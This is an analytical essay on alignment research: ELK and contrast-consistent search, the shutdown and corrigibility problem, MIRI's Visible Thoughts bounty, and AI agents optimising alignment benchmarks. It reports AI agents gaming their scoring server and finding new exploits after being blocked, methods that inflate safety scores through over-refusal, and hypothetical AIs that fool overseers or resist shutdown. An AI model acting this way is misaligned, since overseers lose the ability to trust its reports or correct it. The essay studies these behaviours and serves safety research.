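"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's devices, and a component called the predictor works out what the vault's camera will show if the system follows a given plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos look good to them. It might find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor has to take the trick into account to get the video right, but the people watching see what looks like a safe diamond.

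Christiano and colleagues wanted to add a second component, the reporter, which would answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way to train it is on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, but two different reporters would get a perfect score on those cases. The *direct translator* extracts from the predictor what really happened and puts it in human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and nobody can label such cases correctly for training. If people mislabel some of the simple cases, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

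The researcher with the lie detector has the same difficulty, since her labels record what people took to be lies.

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the training would produce the human simulator. For example, the builder might have a person secretly plan a theft and label the video herself, since she knows what happened even if a viewer would not. The breaker answers that the reporter could simulate a viewer careful enough to check for every trick a person could think of. This reporter would do perfectly in training and still miss a trick that no human could understand. The builder might then have AI assistants teach people enough to follow such tricks. The breaker replies that teaching people everything the predictor knows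 could take far more computing than training the predictor did.

The breaker's world can be unlikely, as long as it is possible. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterward, with little warning. They also expected it to speed up their work, since they could test an idea on a simplified world in their heads instead of waiting for an experiment.

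Other conditions narrow the problem. A solution must require only slightly more computing than training the same system without it, because otherwise developers who skip it would have an advantage. A failure counts only if the system gives a clearly wrong answer to a plain question, even though it understands the question and knows the answer is wrong.

### Entrants who followed the proposers' path

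In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The rules, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, are among the most careful briefs in alignment. They refer to the long report and list nine features of a possible world that had together defeated every existing strategy. ARC warned that better training data alone probably couldn't solve the problem. Entrants could send in a rough outline and ask whether they were on the right track, and ARC encouraged them to ask "dumb" questions in public. A strategy could win without solving the problem if it survived every known counterexample.

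The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, which ARC had reserved for an idea that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took another new idea to defeat. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 8 of the 25 entrants in the first round won prizes.

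About 90% of the entries fell into a few families, and ARC had a counterexample for each.

| Proposed strategy | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The reporter picks at random among stories that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | The reporter hides a code in details that people can't check |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal states are similar | A tiny internal change, such as adding the word "not", may stand for a huge change in the world |
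| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can use | Working out what people will believe may take less information than working out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The best compression may itself rely on simulating human beliefs |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may adopt a new way of representing the world, for which simulating people is easier |

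Helping another AI system was the most popular idea among the prizewinning strategies. ARC listed 16 people or teams under it.

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted to underestimating how much the entries would converge. This looks like a success for the brief, since strangers had learned in a few weeks to think along the same lines as the proposers. It may also show a drawback. Entrants had to satisfy nine listed conditions, with ARC as the only judge, so they had little reason to question the conditions. The outsiders on InnoCentive had an advantage partly because they didn't share the company's assumptions, whereas entrants to this contest learned ARC's. ARC may have found that acceptable, since it wrote in the rules that a major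 purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

Comments on the LessWrong copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* show how some readers misread the goal. One suggested using the way light reflects from the diamond to tell it from a fake image, which would make the vault safer but wouldn't get the AI system to report what it knows. Others were confused by the burglar in the example, since the real worry is that the AI system itself might fool people. An entrant proposed rewarding the system for using concepts that people understand, and another reader answered that this might weaken the predictor, so developers who didn't do it would overtake those who did. The readers who misread the goal had usually overlooked one of the conditions, and the discussion corrected some of them during the contest. Other questions exposed flaws in the brief itself, such as a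 sentence in the report that seemed to name the wrong reporter.

So the entrants weren't held back by a lack of context. It is harder to tell whether their judgment was worse than the proposers', because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hadn't solved the problem either. In its 2021 report, ARC predicted significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. After the contest, ARC needed to reframe the problem itself. It published a paper on a different open problem, formalizing the presumption of independence, which it called central to its approach to ELK. Roughly, this means finding rules for estimating a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone finds a connection.

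### An experiment without the worst case

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues turned ELK into a problem they could test on existing models. They wanted to determine whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity, without human labels or the model's own answers.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers run the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record its internal activity both times. They subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions and for all the "No" versions, so that the difference between those two words doesn't dominate. Then they train a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the activity into a probability that the statement is true. They choose the probe that makes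 this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. The idea was that truth follows this logic and that few other things a model represents would.

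Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. This looked like progress on finding what a model knows when it says something else, although they noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model without misleading it.

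Burns and colleagues wrote that ARC's problem, ELK, is a worst-case theoretical problem, while theirs is an empirical one that current models allow progress on. They also said they had not tested models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test. In a companion post about the paper's place in a larger plan for alignment, Burns listed what the paper did not show. Most importantly, it did not show that the method could tell what a model believes from what a human would say. This is the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator, which was the whole difficulty in ARC's version.

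To address this difficulty, Burns proposed finding all the features in a highly capable model that behave like truth. He guessed that there would be only a few, perhaps the model's own belief and what a human would say. Researchers could then tell them apart by asking questions that no human can answer. The feature for human opinion should come out near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer. The plan assumes that the model doesn't try to hide its beliefs, which ARC's breaker would not have accepted.

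Here lost context mattered more for the people who read the paper than for those who wrote it. Burns knew ARC's problem well, and the paper thanks Christiano for discussions. But a later review, posted under Burns's essay, points out that the essay discusses the danger of finding some other prominent feature instead of truth and the paper never does. Someone who built on the paper alone could have missed that warning, which a paragraph would have supplied. The reviewer also noted that CCS can't tell which of its two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave higher accuracy on the test questions, which uses a little of the labeled information the method was meant to do without.

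### What the probes had found

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, so a probe that obeys the logic of truth isn't necessarily tracking truth. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters. If the number is even, the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. If it's odd, the probabilities are reversed. The two always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

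This proves only that such probes exist, not that training would find one, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. To the end of each prompt in a set of movie reviews that CCS had classified well as positive or negative, they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many runs, the probe instead predicted perfectly which word had been added.

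Other tests were less artificial. When the text mentioned that a character named Alice thought a review was positive or negative, the probes tended to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another test, a few examples showed Alice naming the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's answer for companies, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting point.

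Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the test with the reviews, the probe may have detected only whether two words in the text matched, not what Alice believed. Two simpler methods also mostly gave the right answer about companies. Still, they doubt Burns's guess that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise identifies an assumption in the original method, that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction would be knowledge.

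The human simulator had thus reappeared in an experiment, as Alice. This may be partly because people moved between the projects, as they did with the lasers. Vikrant Varma, a joint first author of the critique, was also on a team that ARC listed among its prizewinners.

The experiment arguably lost the hard part of ELK, and a critic had to bring it back, but translating the problem into an experiment also improved it in a way that ARC's standard didn't allow. In the contest, an idea failed when somebody imagined a world in which it would fail, and reasonable people could disagree about how much that mattered. CCS failed an actual test, in which somebody typed "Banana", so researchers could see which feature the probe had found, measure how often this happened, and reuse the test on the next method. Burns had stated the difference between the two problems, so it is fairer to call this a deliberate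 change of goal than a misreading, though anyone who took CCS for a solution to ELK would be misreading it.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns also co-authored, describes a more recent method. It searches for a set of answers that a model finds consistent with one another, then trains the model on them. On common misconceptions, mathematics and judging helpful replies, this worked about as well as training on human labels. The paper also includes a task on which the method was expected to fail, using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. A proposer with an unusual standard will therefore have to communicate it, whether the executor is a person or an algorithm.

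Fellows at MATS and Anthropic tested such methods under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the usual datasets made the methods look too good, so they built new ones in which something other than truth was more prominent, one kind of answer was more common than the other, or the model couldn't do some of the tasks. They also tested methods that train on easy questions and hope for good answers to hard ones, which is essentially the first strategy that ARC's breaker defeated on paper. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but according to Anthropic, no technique did reliably well on all three challenges.

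These results confirm ARC's worry about easy-to-hard training in one respect, since they show the strategy failing in practice. They don't confirm the worst case, in which a model knows the diamond is gone and says otherwise, because a failure caused by unbalanced data isn't evidence of that. Fabien Roger, who worked with the fellows, had published a critique of CCS in 2023, so they had help from someone who knew how an earlier method had failed. With this kind of supervision, two junior researchers worked on a part of the problem that the 2022 paper had left aside.

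### From corrigibility to an off switch

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once it has been shut down. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, mostly at MIRI, called an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite having reasons to resist. It should tolerate or help with changes to its goals, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure any successors it builds can also be corrected.

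Soares and colleagues then narrowed the problem themselves to an agent with a single shutdown button, and set out five requirements for its utility function, the formula that scores each outcome. One idea was to make up the points the agent would lose by shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points from continuing to work and 0 from shutting down. If it also receives 10 points whenever someone presses the button, it has no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. But it has no reason to keep the button working either. If a successor without a button takes slightly fewer resources to build, the agent will build that one. None of the proposals they examined met all five requirements.

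Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, presented the problem to decision theorists in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The table compares this with what Soares and colleagues wanted. The first five rows list their requirements for the button, and the rest come from their broader description of corrigibility.

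| Requirement in 2015 | In Thornley's version |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Kept |
| Don't prevent a press | Kept |
| Don't cause a press | Kept |
| Build only successors that obey the button | Not stated separately |
| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Kept |
| Don't manipulate or deceive the programmers | Kept only for manipulation of the button |
| Repair or report broken safety measures | Left out |
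| Tolerate or help with changes to its goals | Left out |

Thornley proved that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. The theorems are useful because they show designers that an agent must violate at least one of the conditions to avoid this behavior.

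In a companion essay, a shorter version of his entry in the AI Alignment Awards contest, Thornley proposed giving up completeness. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often aren't like this. Someone may have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still have none if the lawyer's salary rises by $100 a year. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would make her prefer becoming a lawyer. Thornley wants an agent that likewise has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, but that prefers doing better to doing worse for any given running time.

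Thornley adds a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose an agent makes 5 paper clips if it runs for one hour and 10 if it runs for two. It could give up one paper clip to block the shutdown button, which would make the longer run more likely. An ordinary agent might do so. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each running time. Blocking the button leaves 4 paper clips instead of 5 after one hour, and 9 instead of 10 after two, so it is worse either way and the agent doesn't do it.

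Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested part of the idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, with a reward that encouraged them to vary how long they ran. The agents learned to choose between running times more or less at random and to collect coins effectively for each one. This shows that training can produce the intended pattern in a very small setting, but not that the pattern would persist in an agent capable enough to think about its own shutdown button.

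Some researchers doubt that an agent would keep the incomplete preferences that the proposal gives it. Wentworth and David Lorell had argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences can often gain by committing to fill in the gaps. If they are right, a capable agent might give itself complete preferences, which Thornley wanted to avoid.

Others question whether shutdown is the right problem. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024) that the separate requirements should all follow from the single aim of keeping people able to find and fix the system's flaws. On this view, an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone but doesn't mention a broken alarm has learned one behavior that corrigibility produces but isn't corrigible. Christiano had also used the word broadly in a 2017 essay, describing a corrigible system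 as one that helps people stay informed and in control. He expected a roughly corrigible system to help its makers improve it.

If Harms is right about the goal, the shutdown version of the problem leaves out much of what mattered. But the proposers had already left most of that out in 2015, when they chose the shutdown button as a simple case, and Thornley named the problem he was solving in his title. He kept all five requirements for the button except the one about successors, which he dropped as a separate condition. So he didn't misread the problem, though a reader might still mistake a solution to the shutdown problem for a solution to corrigibility.

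The opposite reading, that the original framing was at fault and an outsider improved it, is at least as plausible. Soares and colleagues had looked for a suitable utility function, and an agent that maximizes one has complete preferences. Thornley, trained in a field where philosophers have long argued over incomplete preferences, questioned the assumption of completeness. The people with the most context had not found a solution either. Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, wrote in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to make them do so. It is therefore hard to show that judgment was diluted when others took up the problem, because their work has to be compared with the proposers' own attempts, which also failed.

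Researchers could test how much of corrigibility the narrower problem leaves out. They could train agents by Thornley's method and put them in situations with no shutdown button, such as noticing a broken safety sensor that their overseers don't know about. If these agents reported the sensor as rarely as ordinary agents do, someone would have to solve the rest of corrigibility separately.

### Stories with the author's thoughts attached

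The last problem needed writers more than theorists. MIRI wanted to train language models to write down human-readable thoughts as they worked. To get the training data, MIRI (2021) offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of a new dataset, and more than $1 million in all for anyone who could produce it at scale.

The dataset was to consist of long adventure stories written as role-playing games. According to MIRI's page for authors, one role is the player and the other is the dungeon master, who invents the setting. The author also had to write down what a human dungeon master would be thinking at each step, such as what the player is probably paying attention to or where the tension in the plot comes from. The player wouldn't see these notes, but the people operating the system would.

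*Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement* included an easily missed requirement that the thoughts help construct the story, not explain afterward what had happened in it. For example, "The player hasn't noticed that the rope is fraying, so save that for the bridge" helps decide what comes next, while "The rope broke because it was old" only explains what already happened. Both are sensible notes on the same scene, but a model trained on the second kind would learn to comment on its stories, and its comments might have nothing to do with how it had produced them.

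Some readers missed this distinction. One responded to the announcement by suggesting a published book of annotated *Star Wars* screenplays, but notes on a finished script are mostly the kind of explanation that MIRI didn't want. The distinction was also lost when others passed the request on. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 262*, which offered $100 for good first attempts, described the request to a large blog audience as a specific type of story "with careful explanations". The thread linked to the full instructions, so the short version probably did little harm. But a single handoff between people who wanted to help had replaced the crucial requirement with what it excluded.

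MIRI corrected the brief by publishing answers to common questions in December 2021 and adding an example in January 2022. The example was a partial story of 266 steps that met MIRI's standard and was written by an outside team. An example can convey more than a definition because a writer can imitate the notes without being able to say what makes them good. The story was also evidence that at least one team had understood the goal from a written brief and public discussion.

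Such stories were harder to produce in quantity. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes for complete stories and set the rate for new work at $10 a step, half of what it had paid for early partial stories. It stopped recruiting writers in October 2023. The final shutdown came in May 2024, according to the original announcement and Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*. The page for authors gives May 2023, but this must be a slip, since MIRI was still recruiting writers then. Harlan recalls that MIRI had hoped the bounty would attract someone who could build an organization to produce the dataset, and Harlan's wording suggests that nobody suitable came forward.

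Some early readers misread the goal, but this probably isn't why the project ended. A team had shown that outsiders could do the work, but MIRI struggled to find someone to manage it on a large scale, and a better brief wouldn't have solved that. MIRI had announced the money and then waited for a manager to come forward. Convergent Research dealt with a similar shortage by recruiting founders before it committed money.

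The framing may also have been wrong. MIRI assumed that getting models to write out useful thoughts would take a large collection of thoughts written by people. Within months of the announcement, other researchers found that large models reason better when a prompt shows them a few worked examples, and developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Neither method needed a thousand pages of annotated stories. An executor free to change the method might have found one of these cheaper ones, but MIRI was paying by the step for stories in a fixed format.

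The requirement that readers kept missing remains more relevant than the dataset. Today's models write out their reasoning, but researchers still can't assume that the reasoning produced the answer. It may be a plausible explanation added afterward. One way to check is to change a written thought and see whether what follows changes too. MIRI's finished stories would suit this test. If a dungeon master has just decided to save the fraying rope for the bridge, a reader can easily tell whether the dungeon master later uses it there.

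## AI agents given an alignment problem and a score

The Alignment Research Center had to judge 197 contest entries itself. If a computer can score attempts at a problem, the proposer avoids most of this work, because AI agents can make hundreds of attempts before she has to read any. Anthropic gave AI agents alignment problems of this kind in two 2026 studies. Both studies used a *proxy measure*, a score that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly.

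### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know far more than they do, but nobody can yet experiment on such systems. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied an analogous problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisors to label examples, then trained a much more capable model on those labels, which contained many mistakes. The aim of this method, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, is for the more capable model to outperform the small one.

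The student can do better than its teacher because it learned a great deal in earlier training. It might copy the teacher's mistakes, but it might also infer the task from the labels and apply what it learned earlier. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically closed about half the performance gap between them on standard language tasks. Training the student to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the kind of task Anthropic later gave its agents.

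Burns and colleagues called their measure *performance gap recovered*:

(method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Here "method" is the student's score after training with the method under test, and the ceiling is its score after training on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A value of 0.23 then means the student scored 64.6%, and a value of 0.97 means it scored 79.4%. The value is 0 if the student scores the same as its teacher, and negative if it scores lower.

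Calculating the ceiling requires the correct answers, so researchers can use this measure only on tasks that people can already check. Burns and colleagues also warned that their analogy might make the problem too easy. A future system will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily learn to repeat human errors, like the human simulator in ARC's report. Today's large models have had less reason to learn a small model's errors. They have also been trained on plenty of text by people who can do the tasks being tested, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text. Someone who received only the score would not know that, for these reasons, a value of 1 doesn't show that anyone has learned to supervise superhuman AI.

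### Nine agents and five more days

Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The student was about eight times the size of its teacher and had to predict which chatbot replies people preferred. The agents didn't have the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a score back. They posted findings on a shared forum, exchanged code, and chose their own experiments.

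Two of the researchers had already reached a score of 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the two groups did somewhat different work, because the researchers only tuned known methods while the agents were free to invent their own. *Takes on Automating Alignment* (April 2026) also objects that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments.

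That may be true, but matching the agents' 800 hours with human work would have cost $120,000 before any computing, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid outside researchers in its second study. The agents cost about as much as the two researchers they outperformed, whose work would have cost about $17,000 at that rate if each worked eight hours a day, for a total of 112 hours.

One agent combined the teacher's labels with contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to sort answers into two groups, one true and one false. The original version used some correct labels to decide which group was the true one. The agent instead chose the assignment that agreed more often with the weak teacher, which can work even if the teacher is often wrong, as long as it is right more often than not. The agent then trained the student mainly on examples where the teacher and the probe agreed, and adjusted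 it so that its preference between two replies didn't depend on their order. This method scored 0.93.

Wen and colleagues helped the search most by giving each agent a different, vague hint about where to start, such as studying the student's internal activity or weighting some training examples more heavily. Agents with hints improved faster and ended with a higher score than agents without them, which soon settled on a few similar ideas. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that even the agents without hints reached almost three times the researchers' score.

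The agents did worse with more detailed instructions. In early trials, they progressed much more slowly when the researchers gave them a long list of specific ideas. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and the agents kept pursuing them after early results gave good reason to stop. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because agents with no set procedure tended to run a small test of an idea before committing to full training. Naur would have expected some of this, since he thought a new team often does better to start afresh than to rebuild someone else's understanding. However, Claude had written the list, so the trials don't show that an expert's specific ideas would have hurt. Wen and colleagues also say that they saw these patterns during development and didn't confirm them at full scale.

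### Other datasets and a larger model

The score in the brief was very high, but the proposers wanted methods that would work on other problems too, so they tested two of the agents' best methods on two new datasets. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. In one dataset the student had to judge answers to mathematics problems, and in the other, computer code.

| | Chat replies | Mathematics | Code |
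|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The best method generalized to both datasets, and its score of 0.47 on code was still double the best human result on code. The second method failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below 0.97, so the trial doesn't show that the best method would have failed. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the idea poorly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the larger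 model to state its preferences.

The agents also exploited the score in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen, and found new ways after the researchers tried to stop them. Anthropic disqualified the attempts it detected. These attempts are a particularly clear case of a misread goal, since they did what the brief rewarded but were useless to the people who posed the problem. The researchers wouldn't have submitted such work themselves, so they had never needed to write a rule against it.

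One precaution is to limit what an agent can test itself on. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had a GPT model try to make another model safer. They let the agent test its attempts on 338 questions any number of times, and kept 337 others to test the version it finally chose. This should show whether the agent has only fitted its method to the first set. But both sets came from the same two collections, so a method could pass the final test and still fail on other kinds of question.

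### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a wider test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten ways language models misbehave, such as lying under pressure or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behavior out of a small model. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour.

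The agents' brief defined the failure as a specific behavior and named the benchmarks, usually three to five, that would determine the score. For each benchmark, it gave the model's current result and a one-line hint about how to improve it. The agents never saw the test questions, and the brief didn't name another benchmark that Chen and colleagues held back to check the results.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and then takes a root, so a method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero overall. For example, closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give 53%.

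The 30 human ideas used for comparison came from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to describe a training method. A second expert reviewed every submission. The ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues ran each idea three times, and its author did not revise it.

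The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that training hadn't damaged the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea that did both.

These results are weak evidence of how good the human ideas could have become. Under the geometric mean, a zero on one benchmark gives even a promising idea an overall score of zero, and its author might have fixed the problem after a single look at the results. In one proposal for reducing deception, the author anticipated this, writing that too small a change to the model would score zero "just like a broken one", and called the suggested settings starting values to tune.

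That proposal was the best human idea for the deception problem, and it used the same basic approach as the agents' best method. Both trained a model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct the false statement and accept the true one instead of contradicting every user. The human proposal also included examples to prevent needless contradiction, but it concentrated on questions where the model had given in to pressure.

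Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap on deception, while ideas from six researchers closed 20% on average. But it also says that the agents' method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed more than 60%. A few rounds of tuning might have brought that proposal level with the agents' method.

The agents also benefited from having many attempts. Their result was the best of roughly 150 methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the top result from noisy scores exaggerates how good it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the winner would appear about 8 points better than it was. But the agents' gains weren't just luck, because on all ten failures the top method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark that the agents had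 never seen.

Chen and colleagues conceived the problem and chose how to score it, so the comparison is between two groups working on a problem they were given. One group wrote a plan and never learned what happened, while the other could respond to every result. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, but they treat it as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

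### Starting agents from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they started from an expert's idea. They launched 30 runs with one of the human ideas and 30 without. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve on it. They could abandon it if, after a fair trial, something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well.

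A follow-up by Chen and colleagues on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, compared teams given no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams whose five agents each got a different one. After seven runs of each, the teams without ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was too small to mean much. The teams with five ideas started with a wider range of methods but lost that extra variety within about 20 attempts. Wen and colleagues had found that different starting points helped a great deal, but their hints were much vaguer, and their agents didn't begin with a shared survey of earlier research, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents did.

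Both groups of agents had access to the survey, so even the unguided ones started from a large amount of human work. This makes it harder to conclude that human ideas added nothing. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach. Chen and colleagues say the comparison tests only whether a person needs to set the direction, not whether human ideas help.

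The experiment also gave the agents a document but no access to its author. Agrawal found that companies did better with a university invention when the inventor stayed involved, and an expert who could watch a run might likewise notice a promising result that the agents had passed over. Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that a written idea from an experienced researcher adds little for an agent that can read the literature and run 150 experiments, but they don't show how much an hour a week of that researcher's time would help.

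### Judgment built into the measure

Chen and colleagues made many decisions before the first agent started. For each benchmark, they read about 25 examples and 25 of the model's responses to check that the labels were correct and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. They also rejected benchmarks that duplicated one another and chose models with substantial room for improvement.

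Some of these decisions depended on what they thought the failure was. When they chose which deception benchmark to hold out, they distinguished a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because it was told to, since a fix for one may not affect the other. The researcher who wanted a lie detector would have had to make the same distinction, but she left it out of her one-page brief.

An experiment with a narrower score shows how much the choice of benchmarks mattered. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, the failure in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The agents had done what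 they were told to do, but someone who looked only at the first benchmark would have thought the problem mostly solved.

The same thing happened with jailbreaks. Three teams each improved on a different benchmark they were optimizing, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero. Many of the methods simply made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for this reason had closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted.

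Chen and colleagues had added the check on refusals in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. In a later week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt got 48.0 but failed this check, and the best attempt that passed got 21.6. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with more than twice the score. A newcomer to alignment might not have thought to include the check.

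The measure also had gaps that the researchers' judgment didn't fill. They rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. But the winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the check because 200 test questions were too few to detect drops of that size reliably. Proposers who cared a great deal about the model's ability to follow instructions would need a stricter check.

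The agents also couldn't tell from the score when to stop. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the ranking and tested them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The agents' later progress therefore made little difference on this separate test, although four methods per failure are too few to rule out a slow improvement.

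After such a plateau, improving the test may be worth more than another day of optimization. Researchers in an earlier phase of the lie detector project might have noticed the plateau and looked for a better test, but agents that see only the benchmark scores have no reason to.

### Which judgment the agents could do without

Agents beat experienced researchers and gained nothing from the researchers' ideas, so the proposers' judgment may have been unnecessary. Anthropic suggests that the number of experiments might compensate for a lack of "research taste", an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. Alternatively, the proposers may have already put their judgment into the measure, so the agents benefited from it with every score they received.

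These readings are compatible, because one is about choosing methods and the other is about choosing what to measure. The studies support the first fairly well for problems with fast experiments and a large literature. If an attempt takes half an hour, a poor guess wastes little time, so a good sense of what to try matters less. Polanyi's scientist, who senses that she is getting closer to a discovery, has less of an advantage over someone who can look at the score. If each attempt took a month, that advantage could be large again, and Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to require much longer experiments.

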